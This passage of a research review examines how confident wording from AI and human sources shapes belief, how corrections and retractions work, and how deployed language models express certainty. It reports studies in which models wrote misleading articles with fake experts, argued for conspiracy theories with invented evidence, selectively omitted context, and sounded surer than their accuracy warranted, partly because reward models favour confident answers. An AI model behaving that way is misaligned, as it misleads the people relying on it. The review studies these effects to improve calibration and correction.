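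The design is also limited because people chose between two informants who contradicted each other, rather than reading one answer and deciding how far to believe it. With nothing else to go on, even a small preference for the confident speaker can decide the choice. Rachel Severson, who supervised the poster, also supervised *Children’s Trust of People and Smart Speakers*, which asked 128 children aged five to eight similar questions. Its abstract describes the method but gives no results.

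Chevrier and Massoni (2026), in *When Does Advisor Confidence Improve Decisions?*, compared human and algorithmic advisers who stated their confidence. They distinguish calibration from discrimination, which is whether the adviser is more confident when right than when wrong. Suppose an adviser is right 70 percent of the time and always reports 95 percent confidence when right and 75 percent when wrong. The adviser is overconfident, because their average confidence is 89 percent, but a listener who notices the pattern can tell which answers to accept.

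Discrimination had the most influence on whether participants took the advice and on how accurate they became. The source mattered only when discrimination was high and the advisor was overconfident. In that case, participants were more likely to follow an algorithm than an equally overconfident human. This result comes closest to showing that a confident AI influences people more than a confident person does.

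One explanation is that people see a machine's overconfidence as a quirk of its confidence scale, which they can correct for, and a person's as boastfulness. But differences that appear in only one condition often fail to replicate. This one appeared only when the advisers' confidence was informative. Chatbots whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy would fall into the conditions where the source made no difference.

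AI has a larger advantage over people in live conversations. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions, discuss some of them with a human or AI adviser, and then answer again. In their fourth experiment, participants learned after each conversation whether they had been right. They trusted language models 83 percent of the time and human advisers 65 percent, and a record of good advice increased trust in the models more than in the humans. This fits Colombatto and Fleming's seventh experiment, in which a good record made an algorithm seem more confident, although they did not test a human with a comparable record.

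However, the advisers in these conversations chose their own words. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that language models expressed more conviction and hedged less than people who were paid to persuade. The models' messages were also longer and more complex. People who chat with an AI therefore get both a different source and more confident wording, and either could explain the 18-point lead in Jones's experiment.

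The AI's advantage may also depend on how long people have been talking to it. In the experiment with paid persuaders, the models became less persuasive as the session went on, while the humans did not. Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on AI advisers from the start and became warier only when they saw evidence of mistakes. Without feedback, people still followed the advice 48 percent of the time when the assistant was always wrong. An experiment that tests one answer from an unfamiliar chatbot may therefore measure its influence when it is strongest.

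A literature search up to December 2026 found no experiment that attributes confident and hedged versions of the same text to both an AI and a person and measures belief before and after. *Belief Revision in Human-LLM Communication* (Yuan, Allott and Kissine) describes a planned study that will show 180 people conflicting AI and human answers to general-knowledge questions. The study will vary which source is presented as more accurate, but not how confident either one sounds.

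### How many people a test would need

The missing experiment would be simple to run but large. Its size depends on how much belief change varies from person to person. In the data of Gallegos and colleagues, the average change had a standard error of 0.41 points among 1,601 people, so the standard deviation is about:

0.41 × √1,601 = 16.4 points

Suppose that an experiment divides *N* people equally between two groups, such as readers of a confident AI and readers of a confident person. If *s* is the standard deviation, the squared standard error of the difference between the groups is:

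*s*² ÷ (*N*/2) + *s*² ÷ (*N*/2) = 4*s*² ÷ *N*

An interaction combines four averages, and each comes from only a quarter of the participants:

4 × *s*² ÷ (*N*/4) = 16*s*² ÷ *N*

The interaction therefore needs four times as many people for the same precision. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 percent significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error. For an interaction of 3 points, this gives:

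*N* = 16 × 2.8² × 16.4² ÷ 3² ≈ 3,750

That is about 940 people in each of the four cells. These are the totals for effects of other sizes:

| Size of the effect (points) | People needed for a difference between two groups | People needed for an interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 340 | 1,350 |
| 3 | 940 | 3,750 |
| 2 | 2,110 | 8,430 |
| 1 | 8,430 | 33,740 |

An interaction of 3 points would be fairly large. In Wu's experiment, removing a hedge added 5 points to the effect of an AI's answer, so it would have to add 8 points, or only 2, for a person. If it actually added 6 for a person, an experiment would need more than 30,000 people to detect the difference. The experiment would also need to include hedged, plain and emphatic wording, since the interaction could have one sign between hedged and plain wording and the opposite sign between plain and emphatic wording. That makes six cells, and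 detecting a 3-point interaction with 940 people in each would take about 5,600 people.

A study could use fewer participants if each one judged many claims. If each participant rated 24 claims, saw all three wordings but only one source, and gave ratings that varied as much as those of Wu's participants, about 1,450 people would be enough to detect a 3-point interaction between source and any two wordings. But people who see "might" and "undoubtedly" from the same source can compare them, and may start using the wording to judge which claims to trust, which they could not do with a single message.

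The four-cell experiment with 3,750 people would be informative even if it found an interaction of exactly zero. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −2.1 to 2.1 points, so if confidence added 5 points for an AI, it would add roughly 3 to 7 for a person.

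## What people still believe after a retraction

Decades of research on the continued influence effect show that retracted claims go on shaping people's reasoning. How far a confident chatbot moved a reader's beliefs can therefore still matter after the reader learns, perhaps a week later, that the claim was false. Most experiments on confident wording don't measure this, because they end once participants have rated the claim a second time.

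The best-known test of the effect uses a story about a warehouse fire. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert used it in the 1990s, and *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2018) repeated the test online with the original text. Participants read 15 short messages, one at a time. The sixth implies that carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders fed the fire, and the thirteenth says the warehouse never contained such materials. Participants then answer questions such as "What could have caused the explosions?" An answer like "exploding gas cylinders" counts as using the retracted claim, while "electrical short circuit" does not.

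Researchers can compare these answers with those of people who never read the retraction and people who never read about the cylinders. Those who read the retraction usually mention the cylinders less often than the first group, or about as often. They usually still mention them more often than the second group, even when they correctly recall that the report withdrew the claim.

The online version had 78 American participants, and those who read the retraction mentioned the paint and cylinders less than those who did not. Some of them also read that the fire was arson. Such an alternative explanation usually makes a retraction much more effective, but the two corrected groups had 21 and 25 people, too few to show whether it did so here. Every group had read the original claim, so the experiment also could not measure how much influence the claim kept after the retraction.

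### Why a retracted claim persists

One explanation is that readers build a mental model of the event, in which the cylinders account for the explosions and the fumes. The retraction removes the cause and leaves a gap, so readers may keep the wrong cause because the story makes less sense without one. In *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, Johnson and Seifert tested the prediction that a discredited claim has more influence if it explains the event than if the text only mentions it in passing. Later research supports this prediction. The effect of an alternative cause, such as arson, also fits the explanation, because the alternative fills the gap.

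The other explanation is that people store both the claim and its retraction in memory, but the claim comes to mind automatically while recalling the retraction takes effort. This fits evidence that continued influence is stronger when the claim is more familiar and when people remember the retraction less well. Both explanations could be right.

*The continued influence effect and situation models* (Schaper and Bayen, 2026) describes an experiment from the summer of 2023 in which 435 people in Britain read a report about a waterworks that shut down because of dead fish in the river. A man named in the report blamed a pharmaceutical company for dumping chemicals, and another later said there was no evidence of this. Each man was either a journalist with a record of getting things right or a blogger with a record of getting them wrong. Half the participants learned which he was just before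 they read his statement. The others learned it only after they had read the statement and answered questions about what had happened. All of them rated the claims about the company 45 minutes later.

When participants knew about the sources beforehand, an accusation kept more influence after its retraction if the accuser was credible, and less if the person retracting it was credible. When they learned about the sources afterwards, credibility made no difference. If continued influence depended only on what people retrieve from memory, the late information should have mattered too, because everyone had it by the time of the test. The results therefore favour the mental-model explanation, although Hey and colleagues also report some effects that it cannot explain by itself.

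Chatbot users are like the participants who knew about the source beforehand, so their opinion of chatbots can affect how firmly they believe an answer. Someone who learns only after reading an article that an AI wrote it is more like the other half of the participants, and the discovery may come too late to change their beliefs much.

Explaining where an error came from may not help much either. In *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) gave 365 Americans the warehouse story as a series of tweets. Some read only that the claim was false, while others also read that its source had lied or had made an honest mistake. All three corrections reduced mentions of the paint and cylinders, with no detectable difference between them. By analogy, telling readers that a chatbot "made it up" may work little better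 than telling them the claim is wrong.

Repeating the false claim while retracting it seems safe. Researchers once worried that repetition would make the claim more familiar and so more believable. Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, review evidence that reminding readers of the claim instead reduces its continued influence, probably because they see the contradiction. They also tracked the eye movements of 74 students, who read faster when a retraction included a reminder.

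### How much a correction achieves

Walter and Murphy (2018) combined 65 results in *How to unring the bell* and found an average correlation of 0.35 between receiving a correction and believing the false claim less. In *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) measured how much influence false claims still had after a correction. Across 32 studies with 6,527 participants, they found a correlation of 0.05, which was only just statistically significant.

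A correlation *r* between two groups of equal size converts into a difference in standard deviations:

*d* = 2*r* ÷ √(1 − *r*²)

By this formula, a correction lowers belief by about 0.75 standard deviations and leaves about 0.10. These averages come from different sets of studies, so they cannot be combined into a percentage, but they suggest that a typical correction in an experiment removes most of a false claim's effect.

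Corrections work much less well on real-world misinformation than on misinformation made up by researchers. In Walter and Murphy's data, the correlations were 0.14 and 0.48, or about 0.28 and 1.09 standard deviations. A chatbot's mistakes about medicine or history belong with the real-world claims, since readers often already have some opinion. Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections work less well if the false claim came from a credible source, if people had read it several times, or if time had passed. Corrections work better if they come from the source of the false claim.

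Researchers disagree about whether corrections work on false claims about science. A 2023 meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracín concluded that attempts to debunk such claims do not succeed on average, with an effect of 0.11 standard deviations (−0.04 to 0.26). Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, object that this figure pools two different quantities, how far belief falls after the correction and how far it remains above its original level. The meta-analysis counted the second as negative.

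Suppose a false claim raises someone's belief from 40 to 60 points and a correction lowers it to 50. The correction changed belief by −10 points, and 10 points of the claim's influence remain. Averaging these two numbers gives zero, even though the correction removed half of the claim's effect.

In a published reply, Chan and Albarracin (2025) defend the combined measure as a test of whether corrections overcome misinformation. They report that corrections alone lowered belief by 0.39 standard deviations (0.28 to 0.50). Both sides therefore agree that corrections of false scientific claims work, and 0.39 is the figure to use for how well they work. It may be somewhat too high, because Chan and Albarracin also found signs that researchers leave studies of ineffective corrections unpublished.

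### A misleading article by ChatGPT

Emily Spearing and colleagues tested corrections of AI-written falsehoods in two experiments with a total of 1,223 Americans, reported in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. The subject was trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. Most people have heard of it but have no firm view on it.

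In the first experiment, the researchers had the free version of ChatGPT 3.5 write a one-sided article in favour of the idea, then edited it. The byline named either ChatGPT or "Alex Kennedy", and the instructions repeated the name twice in bold. A control group read about a retiring radio host. After a one-minute word puzzle, participants rated from 0 to 10 how much they agreed with seven statements, including one that lower taxes on companies and high earners would benefit all of society.

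Both bylines led to more agreement than in the control group, and they did not differ significantly from each other. Three further groups read the ChatGPT version with something added:

- a passage beforehand on the strengths of AI, meant to raise trust
- a passage beforehand on how AI reproduces biases and invents information
- ChatGPT's own disclaimer afterwards, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

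None of the three detectably changed how much the article influenced people. The passage on AI's faults lowered participants' trust in AI-generated information in general, but they relied on this article about as much as before. They may have become suspicious without knowing enough economics to see what was wrong with it.

The disclaimer may not have failed completely. The data were about six times as likely if it had no effect as if it had one. But in a rough calculation from the published statistics, the best estimate is that it removed about a tenth of the article's influence, and it could have removed as much as half.

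The second experiment used a more dishonest article. ChatGPT produced 20 misleading statements with fake experts and statistics, and the researchers used the seven that a separate group found most persuasive. One group of participants got a warning about AI that was longer than the one in the first experiment and mentioned invented evidence. A second group read the article and then a 77-word debunking, which said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and listed common criticisms of trickle-down economics. A third group got the warning before the article and the debunking after it.

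The paper tests the differences between groups with a statistic called *F*. When groups are of nearly equal size, as they were here, *F* is proportional to the square of the difference between their averages. The square roots therefore show how much of the article's effect remained. For the debunking, this gives:

√12.05 ÷ √37.51 = 3.47 ÷ 6.12 ≈ 0.57

These are the estimates for all the groups that read the article under ChatGPT's name:

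| What else participants read | *F* against the control group | Share of the effect remaining | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.51 | 100% | |
| Warning before | 18.44 | 70% | 38 to 102% |
| Debunking after | 12.05 | 57% | 25 to 89% |
| Both | 2.16 | 24% | −8 to 56% |

The ranges treat the effect of the uncorrected article as exactly known, so the true uncertainty is greater.

Debunking significantly reduced the article's influence, but only debunking combined with a warning left participants statistically indistinguishable from the control group. Even the combination may not have removed all of the influence. The best estimate is that about a quarter remained, and the data are compatible with as much as half. The evidence that debunking works better than a warning is weak, since the two groups did not differ significantly.

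The debunking had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations. That is less than half the average of 0.82 that Spearing and colleagues cite from Walter and Murphy for corrections that follow the false claim. One likely reason is that the debunking didn't identify which of the seven arguments were false, so someone impressed by the fake professor's figures could assume that the fact-checkers meant the other six.

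By the same calculation, the article raised agreement about 44 percent more under ChatGPT's name than under Alex Kennedy's in the first experiment, and about 29 percent more in the second. Neither difference is statistically significant, but combining them gives a *p*-value of about 0.06. This is weak evidence that the article was more persuasive under the AI's name, and it conflicts with the label experiments in which the AI did slightly worse. But Alex Kennedy was an unknown name with no stated expertise, and many readers may reasonably expect ChatGPT to know more economics than a stranger.

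Spearing and colleagues gave warnings and corrections only to groups that saw ChatGPT's byline, never to readers of the article by Alex Kennedy. Their two experiments therefore cannot show whether a belief acquired from an AI persists more after a retraction than one acquired from a person. Both experiments took about ten minutes, so they also cannot show how much of either belief would remain the next day.

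### When an AI corrects the claim

Newspapers can print a correction for all their readers, but a chatbot's mistake usually appears in one person's conversation, where no fact-checker will see it. The chatbot is often the only source that can retract it. If Walter and Tukachinsky's finding about human sources also applies to chatbots, a retraction from the chatbot that made the mistake should be more effective than one from another source.

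In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) compared a chatbot's corrections of its own false claims with corrections from other sources. They recruited 120 people to chat with Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and said it liked Italian food. Drew then made a false claim about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, participants got a correction from Drew, from a web page or from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry. The paper's test statistics imply that the analysis covered 102 of the 120 participants.

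| Who corrected the claim | Fall in belief (7-point scale) | Trust in Drew (1 to 7) | Drew's perceived expertise (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

All three corrections reduced belief by similar amounts, but each group had about 34 people, so the study could have missed a true difference of nearly a point. Participants thought better of Drew when Drew made the correction. Several saw it as a sign of honesty, and one said that a small error "makes the bot feel more real".

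Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction is the only method that doesn't damage a chatbot's credibility. But participants rated the chatbot, Drew, only at the end, and the study had no group in which Drew made no mistake or its mistake went uncorrected. Outside corrections could have lowered trust, or self-correction could have raised it. The ratings may also differ because participants in the self-correction group had just heard Drew argue a point well, while the others had just heard someone else do so.

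Participants who had told Drew more about themselves changed their minds more when Drew made the correction, but this pattern did not appear with the web page or Dr. Kerry. The correlation for Drew was 0.38, which accounts for about 15 percent of the variation in belief change. The difference between the correlations for Drew and Dr. Kerry was barely statistically significant.

A much larger set of experiments produced stronger corrections. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and had an AI argue for or against it. Those who had heard the case in favour then learned that the AI had misled them, and in a second conversation an AI rebutted each false claim.

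One participant thought there was a 49 percent chance that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After talking to GPT-4o, which supplied invented evidence, the participant was 99 percent sure. After the correction, the figure was 10 percent. The averages moved less dramatically but in the same way. This table shows the change from participants' original belief, in points out of 100:

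| Model | After arguments for the theory | After the correction | After arguments against it only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −5.8 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −3.2 | −12.9 |

Costello and colleagues note that the corrections more than undid the effect of the misleading conversation, but this doesn't rule out a continued influence. Participants began halfway up the scale on theories that were nearly all false, so a good rebuttal would have lowered their belief even if nobody had misled them. People who heard only the case against the theory ended 6 to 10 points lower than those who had first heard the case for it (last column), so the false case may still have had some influence after it was corrected.

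The comparison is imperfect because the corrective conversation addressed the first AI's false claims, while the other conversation could include any argument against the theory. A better test would give the same corrective conversation to people no AI had misled.

Even so, these corrections did far better than the 77-word debunking of the article on economics. They went through each false claim and let participants reply, and they said outright that the AI had deceived them. The result is not limited to older models either. In a later experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by between 16 and 23 points, and corrections reversed those effects too. (GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and belief fell.)

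A correction of this kind needs a false claim to correct. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, it still raised belief in the theories by 4.6 points on average, partly by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context. A fact-checker might find little to retract in such a conversation.

### Days and weeks later

Researchers measured nearly all of these effects within an hour. If people forget a correction sooner than the claim it corrects, the claim could regain influence, as the retrieval explanation predicts.

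The effects of corrections fade over time. Chae, Groeling and Song (2026), in *Time is the fire in which message effects burn*, tracked the effects of fact-checks in two experiments with 6,983 participants and found that they lasted longer when people got simple reminders to think about accuracy. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned extend the power of a fact check with accuracy prompts* reports that, in research on false claims about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, the effect of a fact-check weakened after about five to seven days, and reminders could preserve it for up to two weeks.

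Conversations with an AI may have longer-lasting effects. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) cite earlier experiments in which a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 22 percent, a change they describe as large and durable. The chatbot responded to each person's own reasons for believing the theory, and the effect disappeared when it tried to persuade people without giving counterevidence. Someone who has worked through the reasons against a theory may be able to reconstruct them later, even after forgetting what the chatbot said.

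*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested similar conversations in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The two experiments had 472 and 1,042 participants, all of whom suspected a conspiracy. Talking to the AI lowered their belief more than discussing an unrelated topic or reading a fact sheet. One to two months later, participants were also less inclined to believe in different conspiracies, but only in some of the analyses. This follow-up tested whether scepticism spreads to new subjects, which is harder to achieve than keeping one corrected belief.

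Rani and colleagues tested whether discussing news with an AI gives people a lasting skill at spotting fakes. Over a month, 67 people judged whether news headlines and their images were real, discussed them with an AI, and then judged new ones alone. They were about 21 percent more accurate with the AI's help, but their unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3 percent lower in the fourth week than at the start. Everyone used the AI, so boredom or harder items could also explain the decline. Still, the result suggests that people can hold a corrected belief for a long time without getting better at catching the next false one.

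These delayed tests followed AI conversations that made people's beliefs more accurate. Delayed tests of false beliefs are harder to justify, because researchers would have to leave people misled for weeks. Costello and colleagues corrected the AI's falsehoods before participants left, and so did Sen and Lee.

Time could also change how an AI compares with a person. In what psychologists call the sleeper effect, people gradually stop connecting a message with its source. A reader who discounts a claim because a chatbot made it might later remember the claim but forget the reason for doubting it, so any disadvantage of the AI label would wear off. In Hey's experiment, though, the difference between journalists and bloggers was still there after 45 minutes if participants had known the source from the start. That is much shorter than a week, but it suggests that the discount can become part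 of what people remember about the event.

### Retracting a confident claim

None of these experiments varied how confidently the source made the false claim. Hey and colleagues come closest by varying the source's credibility. If confident wording makes a source seem more credible, as it often does with human advisers, people should still believe a retracted claim more when it was made confidently.

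The courtroom experiments by Tenney and colleagues suggest the opposite, since an error hurt the confident witness's credibility more than the unsure one's. A reader who learns that a chatbot was wrong about something it called "undoubtedly" true may reject the claim more thoroughly than if the chatbot had written "might". In Hey's experiment, information about a source had no effect once participants had taken in the claim, but that information was a general description of the source. Evidence that the source was confident and wrong may be harder to ignore.

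The figures from earlier experiments give a rough idea of how strong this second effect would have to be. In Wu's experiment, an AI's plain answers moved beliefs by 15.6 points and its hedged answers by 10.6. Suppose that a retraction leaves 57 percent of the change, as the debunking did in Spearing's second experiment. It would then leave 8.9 points of the plain claim and 6.0 of the hedged one:

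15.6 × 0.57 = 8.9

10.6 × 0.57 = 6.0

The plain claim would end up with less influence than the hedged one only if the retraction removed at least 61 percent of the plain claim's effect (1 − 6.0 ÷ 15.6) but only 43 percent of the hedged claim's. That is possible, but it would take a sizeable backlash against confident errors.

The backlash might be larger for an AI than for a person, since Dietvorst's participants were quicker to forgive a human's mistakes than an algorithm's. But they were choosing whom to rely on for future forecasts, and someone can stop trusting a chatbot and still believe some of what it told them, just as the readers warned about AI's faults trusted it less but went on agreeing with its article.

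## How deployed assistants express certainty and how users respond

In the experiments on wording, researchers chose how confident the chatbot sounded. Their results matter outside the laboratory only if deployed assistants sound confident when they may be wrong and users seldom question their answers.

### Measuring how sure an answer sounds

Researchers measure expressed certainty by scoring the wording of a model's answers, usually by how confident each answer sounds to readers. They compare these scores with the model's accuracy or with its internal confidence, meaning how strongly its own probabilities or repeated answers favour one answer. A model that gives the same wrong date every time has high internal confidence and low accuracy, so emphatic wording would match its internal confidence but not its accuracy.

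*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) compared wording with accuracy. The researchers first had GPT-5, Grok 3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write answers to 200 factual questions at several levels of confidence. For a question about how old Ken Noda was when President Reagan invited him to perform at the White House, the versions included "I'm pretty sure Ken Noda was 20", "My best guess is that Ken Noda was 20 years old" and "There's a chance Ken Noda was about 20". Online workers scored the confidence of 10,000 such sentences from 0 to 100, and the researchers trained a small program to predict the scores, with a typical error of about 7 points.

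With this program, they could score answers that models wrote without any instruction to hedge. They summarised the mismatch as the expected calibration error. This sorts answers into groups by how sure they sound, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps by group size. Suppose that 80 of 100 answers sound 95 percent sure but only half of them are right, and that the other 20 sound 60 percent sure and 40 percent of them are right:

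0.8 × |0.50 − 0.95| + 0.2 × |0.40 − 0.60| = 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40

A perfectly calibrated model would score 0. The table shows results on SimpleQA, a set of short questions so hard that GPT-5 mini gets only about a fifth of them right. The last two columns use the same score as Steyvers and colleagues, the probability that a random right answer sounds surer than a random wrong one:

| Model | Calibration error, default | Calibration error, told to hedge when unsure | Right answer sounds surer, default | Right answer sounds surer, told to hedge |
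|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

By default, readers could not tell from the wording of GPT-5's answers which ones were right. A single instruction made Claude Sonnet 4's wording much more informative but hardly changed GPT-5's. The last two columns count a refusal to answer as zero confidence, so some of Claude's improvement may come from declining more questions.

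The calibration error also depends heavily on how hard the questions are. A model that always sounds completely certain has an error equal to the share of its answers that are wrong, so its error is lower on easier questions. GPT-5 mini's default error was 0.48 on SimpleQA and 0.25 on questions that people had typed into a search engine. Newer models that answer more questions correctly will also have lower calibration error, even if they hedge no better.

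Readers also disagree about how much confidence a hedge expresses, which a single score doesn't show. Tao and colleagues kept only about a quarter of the workers' 50,000 scores, mainly by dropping those far from the average for each level of confidence. They acknowledge that one person could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean 30 percent and another 70 percent.

### Whether hedges track internal confidence

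Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a way to compare wording with internal confidence. They asked a model the same question 20 more times and counted how many of the new answers contradicted the first. If a model says that Barack Obama was born in 1961 and five of the 20 new answers give another year, its internal confidence is 1 − 5 ÷ 20 = 0.75. They then scored each answer:

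faithfulness = 1 − average of |how sure each claim sounds − internal confidence in it|

The plain statement "He was born in 1961" sounds completely certain, so it would score 1 − |1 − 0.75| = 0.75. A hedge that readers took to mean 75 percent certainty would score 1. The models of the time, including GPT-4, did not hedge unless asked, no matter how much their answers varied.

A model could fail this test and still hedge usefully. If it wrote "perhaps" only when it was nearly certain, regular users could learn to read the word that way, much as the players in Zhou's trivia game learned what the AI's hedges meant. Liu and Cohan (May 2026) tested whether models are consistent enough for this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They gave 13 models questions from 11 datasets and told them to use at most one hedge per sentence when unsure.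 For each hedge, they averaged the internal confidence of the sentences containing it. If "I think" appeared in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, its value would be 0.7.

These values matched the confidence of individual sentences fairly well within a dataset but often less well in a different one. For GPT-5, the average difference was 0.11 in the same dataset and 0.26 in another. The differences were smaller for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest model in the study, at 0.08 and 0.12. But the values of its hedges hardly varied, with a standard deviation within a dataset of only 8 percent of their average, so a reader would learn little from whether it wrote "probably" or "possibly".

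Most models ranked their wordings in a similar order across datasets, but largely because sentences without a hedge differed so much from the rest. When Liu and Cohan excluded those sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. Whether these models hedge is therefore more informative than which hedge they use.

The differences between hedges may be small partly because the questions were easy. A strong model that answers nearly every question consistently has little uncertainty, whichever hedge it uses. Liu and Cohan respond that internal confidence generally ranged from 0 to 1 in each dataset, but a few uncertain answers are enough to produce that range.

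### Certainty in other languages

A hedge that suits English readers may mislead readers of another language. For *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (November 2026), Terranova, Birch and Ross asked native speakers of seven languages how likely an AI seemed to think its answer was to be right, and let them answer with a range. For English sentences, the limits averaged 39 and 61 percent, a gap of about 22 points per sentence. Italian and Hindi speakers saw more confidence than others in the weakest hedges, while Japanese speakers saw less in the strongest claims. Only seven to ten people judged each language, so these differences are tentative.

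The researchers then gave 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each language to 23 versions of freely downloadable models. The probabilities that the models internally assigned to the options matched their accuracy best, followed by the agreement among ten repeated answers, then hedges, and finally percentages written in the answer. These written percentages tended to be multiples of five and were sometimes below 25 percent on questions with four options, where a blind guess has a 25 percent chance of being right.

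Models were better calibrated in English than in the other languages, although the difference from French was not significant. All the models had 32 billion parameters or fewer, and calibration improved with size, so the errors may be smaller in the larger models behind popular assistants. The ranking of methods may change with the task. In a smaller test without answer options, calibration was poor for both hedges (an error of 0.49) and internal probabilities (0.54).

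Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, also measured how readers respond. They gave 7,494 exam questions in five languages to GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, using examples to get the models to express their level of certainty. GPT-4o, which they tested mostly in September 2024, was wrong in 11 percent of its emphatic answers in English and 18 percent in Mandarin. The smaller Llama model was wrong in about half of its emphatic answers across the five languages.

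For the reliance experiment, they recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. As in Zhou's first experiment, they saw only the opening of the AI's answer before choosing whether to rely on it. The researchers multiplied the reliance rate by GPT-4o's error rate to estimate how often someone would rely on an emphatic answer that was wrong:

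| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on emphatic answers | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o's emphatic answers were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Estimated reliance on wrong answers | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The Japanese estimate is 1.57 times the English one. People relied on emphatic answers 1.19 times as often in Japanese, and GPT-4o was wrong 1.32 times as often, so the model's errors contributed more to the difference than people's reliance did. The estimate is rough because the reliance rates come from geography trivia and the error rates from exam questions.

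Participants also relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English. This would make sense if Japanese writers often hedge out of politeness, because a hedge would then be a weaker sign of doubt. GPT-4o followed the same convention, and 59 percent of the expressions of certainty it used in Japanese were weak. Rathi and colleagues conclude that readers' greater reliance cancels any protection from the extra hedges. Their estimate cannot show this, because it covers only emphatic answers and ignores how often the model gives them in each language.

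Rathi and colleagues note that people tend to rely on plain answers even more than on emphatic ones. Models rarely add expressions of certainty unless asked, so their usual wording is the kind readers are most inclined to trust. Leaving out hedges such as "probably" may therefore matter more in practice than adding words such as "undoubtedly".

### Why models state guesses plainly

One possible cause is the text that models learn from. Rathi and colleagues cite a suggestion that online forums contain many confident questions followed by hedged answers. A model that imitates these exchanges could learn to hedge good answers, which would weaken the link between hedging and doubt.

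A second cause is training on human preferences. Developers have people compare responses, train a "reward model" to predict which ones people prefer, and then train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. People tend to prefer answers that sound certain. Terranova and colleagues cite evidence that models are usually well calibrated before this stage and become less so because reward models give higher scores to confident answers.

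Their own results only partly fit that account. Models tuned to follow instructions had less accurate internal probabilities than the untuned versions but were better at stating their confidence when asked. Preference training may therefore make assistants sound certain by default while leaving them able to hedge. Claude Sonnet 4 fits this explanation well, since one instruction cut its calibration error by more than half, but GPT-5 does not.

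Tests that reward guessing could also contribute. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20 percent chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, and admitting ignorance earns none. If a wrong answer lost a point, as in Zhou's game, the same guess would earn 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average. Developers who choose between versions of a model using a test without that penalty will favour the version that guesses. Such a test gives "probably Canberra" the same point as "Canberra", so it explains why a model answers at all but not why it sounds sure. Readers' preference for confident answers can then determine the wording.

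### Making the words match

The easiest way to make a model's wording match its internal confidence is to give it better instructions. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona et al., 2025) measured this match, called faithfulness, in 16 models, giving equal weight to every level of internal confidence. By default, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54, and a model that always sounds completely certain would score 0.5. The researchers then added an instruction that told the model it was good at sensing its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedges. This improved faithfulness by up to 61 percent, with little effect on accuracy. In 83 percent of comparisons, human judges preferred the resulting answers to those produced by a simple request to hedge.

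On questions about people and things, many of them obscure, GPT-4o mini's score rose from 0.57 with the simple request to 0.75 with the full instruction. The model scored about 0.69 when the instructions only gave examples of hedges, so telling it about its self-knowledge accounted for about a third of the gain.

A score of 0.75 is less impressive than it looks, because a model could get it by sounding exactly half sure about everything. If the model's internal confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between that confidence and how sure it sounds is 0.25, so the score is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The instruction could therefore raise the score by making the model hedge everything to a similar degree, without helping readers tell which claims are doubtful. Liu and Cohan's later results give some reason to worry about this, since adding an instruction of this kind to four models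 made the internal confidence behind the different hedges more alike in all four.

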